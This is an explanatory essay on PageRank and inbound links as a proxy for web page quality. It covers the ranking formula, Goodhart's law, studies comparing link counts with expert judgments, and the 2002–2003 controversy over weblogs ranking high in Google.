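# Inbound links as a measure of quality: how the measure failed, from the weblogs of 2003 to later metrics

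## How links became votes for a web page

An inbound link to a web page is a hyperlink from another page. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page built the search engine Google in the late 1990s as doctoral students at Stanford University. Google ordered its results partly by counting and weighting each page's inbound links, on the assumption that good pages attract them. Brin and Page called the resulting score PageRank. It is the best-known product of link analysis, which uses the links between documents as evidence about the documents.

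The assumption that a link was a vote for a page's quality weakened in two ways. First, some groups linked to each other heavily for reasons of their own, and the weblogs of 2003 are the usual example. A weblog, or blog, is a frequently updated site of dated entries, usually with many links. Many weblogs also had a blogroll, a standing list of links to other weblogs that was repeated across the site's pages. Second, other people made links only to rise in Google's results.

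A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a target, the property one wants to find. Here the target is the quality of a page for its readers, and the proxy is the number of inbound links or the PageRank. A search engine cannot directly observe quality, but it can count links, so a ranking by links is only as good as the match between links and quality.

### Matching words

Before the web, retrieval systems were used mostly in libraries and ranked documents by the words in them. Henzinger (2001), in *Hyperlink Analysis for the Web*, describes the classic method, the vector space model of Gerard Salton and his associates. The model turns each document into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. The number for a word rises with how often the document uses it and falls with how many other documents use it, because a word that appears everywhere does little to distinguish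 one document from another. The system turns the query into a list in the same way, multiplies it entry by entry with each document's list, adds up the products and ranks the documents by the total. It may first scale each list to a standard vector length, so that long documents don't rank higher just because they contain more words.

Ranking pages by how closely their words matched the query worked badly on the web even when nobody was trying to fool it. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) reports that this method often returned very short pages made up of the query plus a few words. In one case, a major search engine answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that had a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". Without the weighting for rare words, that three-word page has a similarity of 0.82 to the query, on a scale where 1 is a perfect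 match. A 1,000-word biography that uses each of the two names 20 times, and 960 other words once each, ranks lower, with a similarity of 0.67.

Brin and Page report that the share of web servers on .com domains rose from 1.5% in 1993 to over 60% in 1997, and commercial sites had a financial reason to want a high position in search results. The easiest way to get one was keyword stuffing, which meant repeating a word on a page to match queries for it. Henzinger's example is a page whose owner adds 1,000 repetitions of "car". Some owners set the extra text in an invisible font, so that it reached the search engine without bothering readers, and a small industry of "Web-positioning companies" sold advice on such methods. Brin and Page add that search engines had little success with metadata (descriptive text in a page's code that the browser does not display), because people abused any text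 that readers could not see.

Meanwhile, the order of results was coming to matter more as search engines indexed more pages. The World Wide Web Worm, one of the first search engines, indexed 110,000 pages and documents in 1994. By November 1997, the leading engines claimed to index between 2 million and 100 million. Users still looked only at the first few tens of results, and those were often poor. According to Brin and Page, only one of the top four commercial engines in November 1997 returned its own search page among the first ten results for its own name.

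According to Henzinger, any ranking based purely on a page's content is open to this kind of manipulation. The page's owner writes the content and wants the page to rank high, but most links to the page are on pages that other people control.

### From citations to links

Eugene Garfield developed citation analysis in the 1950s, based on the idea that the references scientists make to each other's papers show which papers matter. Hyperlinks are similar enough to references that the method could also be applied to web pages, and by 1998 people had done so, largely by counting the links to a page. Robin Li's search engine RankDex, for instance, ranked sites by their inbound links in 1996.

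Henzinger points out that a plain count of inbound links treats ten links from poor pages the same as ten from excellent ones. Anyone can therefore raise a page's ranking by creating many other pages that link to it.

The idea of weighting each reference by the standing of whoever makes it is older than the web. In 1895 Edmund Landau suggested scoring chess tournaments so that a win against a strong player counted for more than a win against a weak one. Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin applied the same mathematics to scientific journals in 1976. Brin and Page describe PageRank as citation counting, except that links from different pages count differently and each page's influence is divided by the number of links on it.

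### The PageRank calculation

The idea is recursive. A page gets a high score if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring pages do, and the scores of those pages depend in turn on the links that they receive. Each page splits what it passes on equally among its links, so a link from a page with two links is worth a hundred times as much as a link from an equally high-scoring page with two hundred. Write R(p) for the PageRank of page p, and L(q) for the number of links on page q. Then:

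R(p) = 0.15 + 0.85 × (the sum of R(q)/L(q) over all pages q that link to p)

The damping factor, which Brin and Page usually set at 0.85, is the share of a page's score that it passes on through its links. The remaining 0.15 goes to every page, whether or not anyone links to it.

Brin and Page explain the formula with a "random surfer", who starts on a random page and clicks on links without going back. At each step there is an 85% chance that the surfer follows one of the links on the page, each equally likely, and a 15% chance that the surfer gets bored and starts again on another random page. (Brin and Page mistakenly describe the damping factor as the chance of boredom, but in their formula it is the chance of following a link.) A page's PageRank is proportional to the share of time the surfer spends on it in the long run.

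The formula seems circular, because calculating a page's score requires the scores of the pages that link to it. Iteration solves this by starting every page with a score of 1, then repeatedly putting the current scores into the formula to calculate new ones. Each round leaves at most 85% of the previous round's total error, so the scores converge on the same values whatever the starting scores. These final scores form the principal eigenvector of a matrix built from the links, which is the one set of scores that another round leaves unchanged.

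Take a web of four pages. Page A links to B and C, page B links to C, page C links to A, and page D links to B and C. Nobody links to D. The formula gives four equations:

- R(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × R(C)
- R(B) = 0.15 + 0.85 × (R(A)/2 + R(D)/2)
- R(C) = 0.15 + 0.85 × (R(A)/2 + R(B) + R(D)/2)
- R(D) = 0.15

In the first round, C receives half of A's score, all of B's and half of D's, for a total of 2, so its new score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 2 = 1.85. In the second round, C's higher score raises A's to 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 1.72. After that, the scores rise and fall by smaller and smaller amounts.

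| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.82 | 1.51 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 1.55 | 0.15 |
| 13 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 1.55 | 0.15 |

From the thirteenth round on, the first two decimals of each score no longer change. A plain count of inbound links would put C first with three, then B with two, A with one and D with none. PageRank puts A well ahead of B, because A's only inbound link comes from C, which has the highest score and links to no other page. That link is worth 1.32. B's two links are worth 0.62 (from A, which splits its score between B and C) and 0.06 (from D, which has a very low score).

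The four scores add up to 4 because Brin and Page's formula makes the total equal the number of pages. Their statement that all PageRanks add up to one is a second slip. Henzinger's version divides the constant term by the number of pages, so its scores are probabilities. In the example, the surfer spends 38.7% of the time on C, 36.6% on A, 20.9% on B and 3.8% on D.

Some pages link to no other page, and any score that reached them would be lost, so the procedure usually treats them as if they linked to every page. It also scales well. Brin and Page could score 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-size workstation. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (Page, Brin, Motwani and colleagues, 1998) reports that a network of 322 million links needed only about 52 rounds.

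### What else went into the ranking

A page has the same PageRank whatever the user searches for, so Google combined PageRank with text matching to answer queries. Brin and Page describe how the prototype handled a one-word query: it sorted the occurrences of the word on a page by type, such as title, web address, large print or small print, and gave each type its own weight. Additional occurrences raised the score at first but soon added nothing, which limited the benefit of keyword stuffing. For queries of several words, the program also graded how close together the words were, on a ten-step scale from an exact phrase to "not even close". It added the results into a text score, which it combined with PageRank to produce the final rank.

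Brin and Page designed Google's ranking so that no single factor could have too much influence. They did not explain exactly how they combined the text score with PageRank, and they called the choice of weights "something of a black art". To adjust the formula, they had trusted users rate results and then checked how each change affected past searches. Because PageRank was only ever part of the ranking, an outsider could not be sure how much of a page's rise or fall in Google's results came from links.

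Links also counted through their anchor text, the clickable words, which a search engine can treat as a description of the page linked to. Most engines associated those words only with the page containing the link. Google also associated them with the destination, because Brin and Page had found that they often described a page more accurately than the page's own text did. This also let Google find images, programs and pages that its crawler had never fetched. The prototype's top result for "bill clinton" was one such page, which Google had judged a good answer from anchor text alone. Brin and Page recognized the risk that their engine could in principle return a page that had never existed, if somebody had linked to it.

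A link gave its destination both a share of the linking page's score and a label, the anchor text, which the person who made the link chose. These labels were plentiful, as 24 million pages yielded over 259 million anchors.

### What a link had to mean

Henzinger's first assumption of link analysis, which it needs in order to find good pages, is that when page A's author links to page B, that author is recommending page B. This assumes that the author looked at page B, thought well of it, and reached that view without pressure from B's owner or from everyone else linking there. Henzinger acknowledges that this independence is uncertain. She writes that the other pages were "hopefully" the work of independent authors, which would make the evidence unbiased.

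Many ordinary links fail the test. Some only take the reader back to a site's home page. Others join two pages on the same host, and Henzinger notes that a ranking scheme can leave these out because their authors may be affiliated. A writer who links to a page to mock it adds to its score, just as an admirer does, because the formula uses the linking page's score and the number of links on it but not the reason for the link.

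When a link does reflect a judgment of quality, even one can be strong evidence. Brin and Page give the example of a page whose only inbound link is from the home page of Yahoo!, then a directory that human editors maintained. They argue that such a page is generally worth a look because Yahoo! would probably not link to a broken or bad page. They also report that a study of how phone calls distract drivers came first in their prototype's results for "cellular phone" because of its high PageRank. They remark that a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have had trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

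It was also somewhat unclear what the score was supposed to measure. Brin and Page call PageRank a "quality ranking" in one place and a measure of "citation importance" in another. Page and his colleagues claim that it measures the human interest and attention devoted to pages. These are different things, since a notorious page gets a lot of attention and an excellent page on an obscure subject gets hardly any. While PageRank competed with keyword matching, the difference was probably too small to worry about, because a page that ranked well on either quality or attention was much better than one that repeated "car" a thousand times.

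### What Google's founders expected about manipulation

The founders foresaw that people would try to cheat, and they thought they had a defence. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* contrasts the web with academic publishing. Web pages, unlike papers, are published without review, and a simple program can produce huge numbers of them. Sites that compete for profit will adapt to whatever search engines measure. Any method that counts features people can copy is therefore open to manipulation, including a bare count of inbound links.

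A later section of "The PageRank Citation Ranking: Bringing Order to the Web" argues that PageRank resists manipulation by commercial interests, because a page can rise only by getting a link from an important page or from many unimportant ones. At worst, the paper says, someone might buy links as advertisements on important sites, but the price should keep that under control.

The second half of this argument looks weaker than the first. The price of a link deters a buyer only if it exceeds what a high rank is worth to that buyer, and a high rank became worth more as more people used Google. As for "a great many unimportant ones", the founders had just explained how easily a program could produce them.

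Brin and Page write that it can become "nearly impossible" to mislead the system under a variant of PageRank in which the bored surfer always restarts from one chosen page or group of pages. In that variant, a new page with no inbound links has a score of zero, so even a thousand such pages have no score to pass on. The standard formula gives every page 0.15 even if nothing links to it, and the page can pass on 85% of that, which made link farms (sets of pages built to pass score to a chosen page) possible.

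PageRank was harder to manipulate than its closest rival, Jon Kleinberg's HITS algorithm, also from 1998. HITS scores pages separately for each query, using only a few thousand pages: the matching pages and those linked to or from them. Henzinger points out that a few added links in so small a network can change the scores considerably. PageRank uses the whole crawled web, so a few extra links from obscure pages make little difference.

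Resistance of that kind makes cheating harder but does not end it. By January 2001 Henzinger, then director of research at Google, was reporting that Web-positioning companies had begun to create hyperlinks to boost their clients' pages once search engines started to use link analysis. She advised search engines to design more sophisticated techniques and keep them secret, because any disclosure led to more attempts at manipulation. Brin and Page had complained three years earlier that commercial secrecy kept search technology "a black art", and had hoped to move more of the work into the open.

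### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, made the general observation behind this episode in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy. "Any observed statistical regularity", he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Radix UK's *Big data* quotes a later interview in which Goodhart called this "a throwaway line in a speech".

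The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on the auditing of British universities. She was adapting the line "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996). Both use "target" for a number that people are told to reach. In the vocabulary of proxy and target, that number is the proxy, and they warn that it becomes a worse measure when people start to aim at it.

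The change of wording lost part of Goodhart's point. Davies notes in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart was talking about a regularity, which is a relation between two things, and that a measure is only one of them. In Britain, the money supply had a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity, but the relation broke down when the authorities tried to use the money supply to control them. Davies contrasts this with a thermostat, which both measures and targets room temperature without making its readings less accurate. Problems start when people target something that only used to correlate with what they care about. Davies advises targeting the real thing, but a search engine can't do that because nobody can measure the quality of millions of pages directly.

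In Goodhart's version of the law, what can collapse is the tendency of well-linked pages to be good. The link count itself stays accurate, because a page with 500 inbound links has that many whatever its owner did to get them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this kind of collapse happens. For links, a simpler division by motive explains much of it.

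Structural divergence is a gap between proxy and target that arises from ordinary behaviour, without anyone trying to change the score. Deliberate manipulation is an attempt to raise the proxy without raising the target. Word matching had already suffered from both. The "Bill Clinton Sucks" page ranked high because the method happened to favour short texts, and its author may well not have been thinking about search engines. The owner who typed "car" a thousand times did it to rank higher.

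A blogroll can inflate a site's link count innocently. Suppose a weblogger adds a friend's site to a blogroll that appears on all 500 of the weblog's archived pages. That one decision creates 500 inbound links, and the weblogger would have made it even if Google had never existed. Someone who sets up 500 pages to link to a shop would not have bothered without Google. A rough test is therefore whether the link would exist if no search engine counted it.

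Goodhart's own wording fits the shop better than the blogroll, because he was describing what happens under pressure, and nobody was putting pressure on the blogroll. The two cases also need different remedies. A penalty may deter the shop's owner, but the weblogger has done nothing that needs deterring, so the only remedy there is to count the links differently. Telling the two cases apart depends on knowing the motive for a link, which the data don't show. Links between two sites whose owners are friends look the same as links between two sites whose owners have struck a bargain.

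## How closely link counts matched quality

How badly the link count failed depends on how well it worked at first, which depends on what "quality" means. In this debate the word has had at least four meanings: merit in the eyes of people who know the subject, relevance (how well a page answers a particular query), popularity, and accuracy. A page can rate high on one and low on another. *Experiments in Social Data Mining*, by Amento, Terveen and colleagues, compares a student paper on Shakespeare's sonnets with a collection of literary criticism. The two are equally relevant to the sonnets, but the criticism is much better. The student paper might still have more readers, and the criticism might still contain factual errors.

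### Fan sites rated by experts

*Does “authority” Mean Quality?* (Amento, Terveen and Hill, 2000) reports the most direct test of links against expert judgment. *Experiments in Social Data Mining* is a later, expanded account of the same work, so the two count as one test.

The researchers chose three television series (*The Simpsons*, *Babylon 5* and *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*) and two musical acts (the Smashing Pumpkins and Tori Amos) as topics. The Yahoo! directory listed 824 sites on these topics, too many for experts to rate, so the researchers first had 40 people from a local university each pick the 15 best sites on one topic. The experts then rated all 147 sites that at least two people had picked, 38 of the 154 that only one person had picked, and 19 of the 523 that nobody had picked.

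The experts were people at AT&T Labs, where the researchers worked, who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic. Each received $20. Four experts rated sites about *The Simpsons*, and three rated sites for each of the other topics. They saw only a list of web addresses, in random order, and had to visit each site and score it from 1 to 7. A good site was supposed to give generally useful information and a good overview of the topic.

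The experts mostly agreed. The average correlation between two experts on the same topic was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, though it ranged from 0.58 for Tori Amos to 0.87 for *Babylon 5*. A site counted as good if most of its raters gave it at least 5, and 32% of the sites met that standard.

Amento and colleagues then ranked the sites by various measures and checked how many of the top five and top ten were good. Two of the measures, authority score and hub score, come from Kleinberg's HITS algorithm. A site has a high authority score if good hubs link to it, and a high hub score if it links to good authorities.

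| Sites ranked by | Good sites in top 5 | Good sites in top 10 | Average rating of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound links | 76% | 60% | 4.69 |
| Number of pages | 72% | 63% | 4.72 |
| Authority score | 72% | 60% | 4.69 |
| PageRank | 72% | 58% | 4.51 |
| Number of images | 64% | 63% | 4.64 |
| Outbound links | 52% | 50% | 4.19 |
| Number of audio files | 52% | 38% | 4.09 |
| Hub score | 48% | 45% | 4.18 |
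| Similarity of text to the topic | 44% | 53% | 4.13 |
| Size of home page | 32% | 30% | 3.64 |

(The column for good sites in the top ten leaves out the Smashing Pumpkins, who had only seven good sites.)

Inbound links were good at identifying quality sites. On average, nearly four of the top five sites were good, compared with between one and two in a random five. PageRank did no better than the plain count. Across all five topics, 19 of the 25 top sites were good when ranked by inbound links and 18 when ranked by PageRank, a difference of only one site. The first five measures in the table did not differ significantly from each other in average rating, but they scored higher than the rest.

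The number of pages on a site matched quality as well as any link measure did. Amento and colleagues guess that it reflects how much effort the owner put in. A page count would be even easier to fake than links, since an owner can add pages alone, but the owner of a *Buffy* fan site in 2000 had little reason to do so.

PageRank did not beat a plain count, but this is weaker evidence against it than it looks. The researchers' crawler fetched only the sites in the Yahoo! collections, so links from the rest of the web did not count, and PageRank ran on networks of at most 258 sites. Yahoo!'s editors had already removed most of the irrelevant pages whose links a more sophisticated measure is supposed to discount. The two rankings were also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93. The plain count was itself fairly careful, because it counted linking sites rather than individual links, so a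 blogroll on 500 pages of one weblog would have added only one to the total.

The choice of sites may have affected the results too. Sites that nobody picked made up 63% of the collection but only 9% of those that the experts rated. A poor site with many inbound links would probably not have been rated, which would make the link count look better than it was. Amento and colleagues instead think that the advantage of these measures over random choice would grow with more bad sites in the sample, but their data can't show whether it would.

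The 40 pickers also took part in a second experiment, in which half used the Yahoo! listing and half used TopicShop, a program that displayed each site's inbound links, number of pages, thumbnail images and other features. On average, the TopicShop users picked 7.4 of the experts' 15 highest-rated sites and took 38 minutes, while the Yahoo! users picked 4.5 and took 53 minutes. The TopicShop users rated the link count as the most useful feature, but because they also saw the other features, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from links.

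Still, these are probably the cleanest data on the original assumption, because Google was less than two years old when the first paper appeared, and fans who linked to each other's sites were unlikely to be thinking about search rankings.

### Large companies and famous brands

*Predicting Fame and Fortune* (Upstill, Craswell and Hawking, 2003) reports a larger test, which used the home pages of 5,370 companies listed on US stock exchanges. The researchers took each page's PageRank from Google's browser toolbar, which showed it on a scale from 0 to 10, and its number of inbound links from Fast, a rival search engine with a crawl of similar size.

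The average company had a PageRank of 5.3. Companies in the Fortune 500, which lists those with the highest revenue, scored about one point more than the others. So did companies on *Fortune*'s Most Admired list, which is based on ratings by peers. Companies with one of *Business Week*'s top 100 global brands scored about two points more. Link counts predicted membership of these lists just as well as PageRank did.

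The pattern suggests that links tracked fame more closely than merit. Technology companies also got about one extra point, and information technology companies on *Wired* magazine's list of 40 leading firms got two. Upstill and colleagues treat this as an undesirable bias. A likely explanation is that people who made web pages in 2003 were unusually interested in technology. If so, the bias is a case of structural divergence, because the extra links would have appeared even if nobody cared about rankings.

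The correlation between PageRank and the logarithm of the link count was 0.767. (On a logarithmic scale, going from 100 links to 1,000 is the same size of step as going from 1,000 to 10,000.) But Akamai, an internet services company, had a PageRank of 9 with about 17,000 inbound links, while the chip maker ESS Technology had a 3 with over 22,000. Upstill and colleagues looked at large exceptions like these and saw no sign that PageRank was a more accurate measure of the sites than the link count.

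They also tested the founders' claim that PageRank resists manipulation, using 280 nearly empty pages that linked to a company selling higher search rankings. If the claim were true, these spam pages should have needed more links than ordinary pages to reach the same PageRank. But the median spam page with a PageRank of 6 had 44 inbound links, while the median company page with the same score had 1,168. Google may already have removed the spam pages that PageRank exposed, which would bias this sample, but PageRank was clearly not enough to catch the ones that remained.

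The study used a company's revenue or reputation as a proxy for the quality of its home page, without rating the websites themselves, and a rich company can have a terrible website. The toolbar score was also a poor guide to quality within a site. Apple's home page scored 10 and its page for a 15-inch laptop scored 7, mainly because other sites tend to link to home pages. Google had also transformed the scores in an undisclosed way to fit the scale.

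### Universities, films and tennis players

Nelson, Klein and Magudamudi (2008), in *Correlation of Expert and Search Engine Rankings*, asked the question in reverse: if experts rank something highly, do search engines rank its web page highly? They used eight lists, covering:

- universities in North and Latin America
- US business schools
- US companies by revenue
- the best places to live in the US
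- male tennis players
- female tennis players
- hit songs, by sales and radio play
- films, by the votes of users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb)

They gave each item one web address, such as harvard.edu for Harvard. For a song, they used the artist's home page. They tested the films twice, once with IMDb pages and once with Wikipedia pages. On February 8, 2008, they had Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Live Search rank these addresses without any search words, and compared the rankings with the top 10, 25 and 50 of each list.

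They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. For the top ten universities, Yahoo's ranking scored 0.51, which means that it matched the experts' order on 34 of the 45 pairs and reversed it on the other 11.

Only five of 57 comparisons between an expert list and a search engine's ranking showed a statistically significant correlation stronger than 0.40, and one of those was negative. Google ranked *Money* magazine's ten best places to live in closer to reverse order (tau = −0.51). The four positive results were Live Search on the top ten female tennis players (0.64), Yahoo on the top 10 and top 25 universities (0.51 and 0.47), and Google on the top 25 business schools (0.42).

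This probably understates the agreement. Four more correlations were positive and statistically significant but fell below 0.40, including three for lists of 50. With only ten items, a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate relationship in a short list could easily be missed. But 57 comparisons should produce about three significant results by chance.

Nelson and colleagues were also measuring whole search engines, which ranked pages by more than links. The engines often disagreed with one another, and only six of 42 comparisons between them passed the same test. Some of the mismatch with the experts therefore came from the other factors in the engines' rankings.

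Even so, the lists based on popularity matched link counts poorly, which does not fit well with the view that links simply measure popularity. None of the comparisons for hit songs was significant. Nelson and colleagues suggest that timing matters, because a new hit may rise faster than people can link to the artist's page. They add that *The Godfather*, first on the IMDb list, came out in 1972 and may no longer attract many new links. Among companies, the oil refiner Valero Energy ranked 16th by revenue and Microsoft 49th, but Nelson and colleagues would expect Microsoft's site to rank higher.

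These results don't necessarily conflict with the company study. Upstill and colleagues compared Fortune 500 companies with thousands of ordinary ones, while Nelson and colleagues compared the items at the top of a list with each other, which is a much harder test. A link count could be good at distinguishing famous universities from obscure ones but useless for deciding which of two famous ones is better.

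### Relevance and accuracy

In *Beyond PageRank*, Richardson, Prakash and Brill of Microsoft ran a far larger test. They had about 500,000 ratings by human judges of how well pages answered 28,000 real queries. To get one score per page, they ignored the query and kept the page's highest rating, reasoning that a page that answers some query well is probably a decent page. They calculated PageRank on a crawl of 5 billion pages.

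Richardson and colleagues found that when the judges rated one page above another, PageRank put the two in the same order 56.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that combined PageRank with many other features, including the words on the page and how often people visited it, got 67.3%. Simple features of the page and its address, without any link data, also did better than PageRank.

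The 76% in the fan-site study and the 56.7% here are shares of different things, so the drop between them doesn't show that the measure decayed over time. The first is the share of good sites in a top five, where chance would give 32%, and the second is the share of pairs in the right order, where chance would give 50%. The pages also differed, because the judges here mostly saw results that a search engine had already selected as reasonably relevant, which left out the obviously bad pages. By then people had also been making links to influence rankings for years, and no study of the web at that time could show how PageRank would have done without those links.

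*Quality-Biased Ranking of Web Documents* (Bendersky, Croft and Diao, 2011) gives an example of differences between pages that links can fail to reflect. In a search of US government pages for "low white blood cell count", a standard text-matching method ranked an irrelevant page first and a highly relevant one third. The two had similar PageRanks but differed in readability and layout. When the researchers added measures of page content, the relevant page rose to first and the irrelevant one fell to 11th.

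Bendersky and colleagues come closest to treating accuracy as part of quality, saying that a good page should be trustworthy and up to date. But they used ten features, including average word length, the share of text in tables and the depth of the web address, and none of the ten involves checking a fact. The fan-site experts rated usefulness, the company lists measured size and reputation, and Microsoft's judges rated relevance. None of these tests shows whether pages with many inbound links were more likely to be accurate.

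## Weblogs in Google's results, 2002 to 2003

In 2002 and 2003, a number of searchers, journalists and webmasters complained that Google ranked personal weblogs above better-informed sources because webloggers linked to each other so much. They argued that links from weblogs meant something different from links from other sites, a difference that an average over hundreds of sites can hide. Webloggers and search specialists disputed how serious the problem was, and neither side counted systematically. Most of the evidence comes from searches that somebody happened to try, so it can show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

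### Habits that raised weblogs

Blogrolls were the best-known reason weblogs ranked well in Google's results, but webloggers had other habits that helped, some of which had little to do with PageRank.

*Will Google stop indexing web logs?* (McCullagh, 2003) reproduces much of a column by Neil McIntosh of the *Guardian*. McIntosh thought weblogs were bound to attract Google's attention because their pages were simple, changed often and relied on links for context. He believed Google rewarded all three traits, though links mattered most.

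Google may have rewarded frequent changes heavily. According to Tabke (2003), in *An Open Letter to TheRegister.co.uk*, Google updated its full index only once a month, but a crawler that webmasters nicknamed FreshBot fetched new and changed pages almost continuously. Google gave these pages a boost for about 72 hours, during which a page could jump into the top five for any word. Someone who wrote a weblog every day always had a boosted page, while a company that changed its site twice a year would have had one for about six days a year. Brett Tabke was outside Google, but he ran WebmasterWorld, a forum whose members had studied Google's rankings for years.

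Weblogs also came up for queries that they didn't answer. In *Google & BlogNoise*, fplanque (2003), who wrote weblog software, blamed much of this on page layout, because webloggers put many unrelated posts on the same page. A page with one post about a trip to Java and another about a broken printer could match a search for "Java printer". Google's prototype had graded how close together the query words were, which would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

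The worst results were probably trackback pages. Trackback, a feature of the weblog program Movable Type, let one weblog notify another when it linked to an entry. Each entry had a separate page for these notices, which was empty if nobody had sent one. In October 2003 Yaco-Mink (2003) posted a search in which six of the first seven results were trackback pages.

Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, wrote an article on his weblog about a hoax photograph of John Kerry and Jane Fonda. In *mysteries of google dept*, Froomkin (2004) reports that in about two days, more than a thousand people whose searches included "Kerry" and "Fonda" landed on the article's empty trackback page instead of the article.

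Froomkin did not know why. One possible reason is that the trackback page contained little besides the article's title, and short pages like that had always scored well on word matching. He could have kept Google away from these pages by listing them in robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should skip. But he wondered whether that would be "a sort of unilateral disarmament". It would remove pages that ranked well without moving his articles up, and a visitor to an empty page might at least go on to the article. This is the hardest complaint about weblogs to dispute, because an empty page was clearly not the better result.

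### How mutual links multiply a score

The PageRank formula shows how much a group can gain when its members link to each other. Suppose that a group of weblogs would have a total score of T if none of them linked to another member. T consists of the 0.15 that every page receives and whatever links from outside the group bring in. Now let a share s of the links on each weblog go to other members. The group passes on 85% of its total score G, and a share s of that comes straight back, so:

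G = T + 0.85 × s × G

Solving this for G gives:

G = T / (1 − 0.85s)

If half the links stay inside the group (s = 0.5), its score is 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. If 90% stay inside (s = 0.9), the score is 4.3 times as high. A group that never links to anyone else gets the maximum multiplier, 6.7. The multiplier is the average number of pages that a random surfer who enters the group will visit before leaving it.

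In an invented example, 100 single-page weblogs have a total score of 50 before they start linking to each other. Their total rises to 87 at s = 0.5 and to 213 at s = 0.9. The total of all scores on the web is fixed, so other pages lose what the group gains. The weblogs pass 42.5 to the rest of the web when they have no internal links, but only 18 at s = 0.9, even though their total score is then over four times as high.

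(The calculation assumes that outside links bring in the same amount in each case. That is reasonable for a group that makes up a tiny part of the web.)

Like weblogs that link to one another, a newspaper whose pages mostly link to each other keeps its score. Mutual linking therefore gave weblogs an advantage over sites that linked out more, but not necessarily over other large sites. A search engine can disregard links within one host, as Henzinger suggested, but that rule would miss links between weblogs on different hosts with different owners.

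A group with high scores can also raise the score of a page outside the group with only a few links. A small set of weblogs, known as the A-list, received most of the links among weblogs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12 A-list weblogs each have a score of 20 and contain 40 links, and that all of them link to a new essay. The essay receives 0.85 × 12 × 20/40 = 5.1. Now suppose that 400 people with obscure pages link to a different essay. Nobody links to their pages, so each page has a score of 0.15, and each contains 10 links. That essay also receives 0.85 × 400 × 0.15/10 = 5.1.

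### "Dave" and "Demosthenes"

By October 2002 the effect was visible in searches for ordinary names. The Register's *Google explains new page rankings* gives two examples from around that time. Dave Winer, who sold weblog software and wrote a well-known weblog, had been Google's first result for "Dave". Another weblog had ranked first for "Demosthenes", ahead of the ancient Greek orator, and its author agreed that this was absurd.

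Google then released a new index. Winer lost first place but still ranked above the Dave Matthews Band, a result he called "ridiculous". A page about the orator appeared third. A web developer whose online journal had dropped from first to sixth complained that the new index was "seriously degraded", but admitted that the old one was "probably not fair".

These cases are better evidence than the more famous one that followed, because many pages competed for both names and some of the people who said the rankings were wrong had benefited from them.

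The Register interpreted the new index as a correction for weblogs. Matt Cutts, a software engineer at Google, denied that Google was reacting to any particular search. He said that Google loved the weblogging community because it produced useful content and helped categorize the web. According to Cutts, human evaluators tested each index before its release, so Google had a check on quality that did not depend on links. A general improvement could have moved some weblogs down in the results even if Google was not targeting them.

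The complaints continued after the change. In February 2003 Google bought Pyra Labs, which ran the weblog service Blogger. *Google & Blogs* (2003), a weblog post from that week, reports that several people, mostly high-school students, really disliked getting weblogs in their search results. They wanted "authoritative sites", though they couldn't define the term. The sample was small and informal, as the post acknowledges. The post also rightly points out that only people with the skills and resources to publish on the web could make the links that counted as votes, and that the growth of weblogs had changed the mix of people making them.

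### The "second superpower"

The best-known episode began on February 17, 2003. After a weekend of huge protests against the coming invasion of Iraq, Patrick Tyler wrote on the front page of the *New York Times* that there might still be two superpowers, the United States and world public opinion. Peace groups started calling the protests "the second superpower", and within a month Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, was using the phrase too.

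James Moore, a management consultant, then published an essay called "The Second Superpower Rears its Beautiful Head". Andrew Orlowski, who covered technology for the British news site The Register, searched for the phrase shortly afterwards and found Moore's essay in first place. In *Anti-war slogan coined, repurposed and Googlewashed … in 42 days*, he wrote that the essay held all but three of the first thirty places, presumably counting pages that quoted or discussed it.

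Orlowski accused webloggers of taking a phrase that millions of protesters had made famous and giving it a "neutered" meaning, about people organizing themselves through the internet. He blamed a few A-list technology weblogs and their followers: "Possibly a dozen, but no more than 30, we'd guess." He called this a Googlewash and said it had taken 42 days.

The number of webloggers is a guess, as Orlowski says, and he names only two who had picked up the essay, Dave Winer and Doc Searls. The 42 days run from Tyler's article to March 31, the date on Moore's essay, and don't include the time the essay took to reach the top of Google. People were already discussing Orlowski's article on April 3, so if the date on the essay is right, the essay reached the top within about three days.

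Such a quick rise makes Orlowski's explanation less likely. He thought webloggers' links had given the essay enough PageRank to dominate the results. But if Tabke was right, Google did not count links to a new page until the next monthly update. The essay could have come first simply because it was new and had the exact phrase in its title.

Tabke gave his account of the index in response to a second complaint. Orlowski's article had dropped in the results for "googlewashed", a word he had coined, and he suspected Google of interfering. Tabke thought the article had merely lost its 72-hour boost, while weblogs that had discussed it more recently still had theirs. He predicted it would rise again after the full update. Another member of his forum replied that this was no excuse, because the boost gave certain webloggers disproportionate power. If so, weblogs still had an unfair advantage,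 but it came only partly from links.

Orlowski also had no record of the results before the essay appeared. He wrote that a search a week earlier "would have shown" the original phrase spreading, but he didn't say that he or anyone else had run that search.

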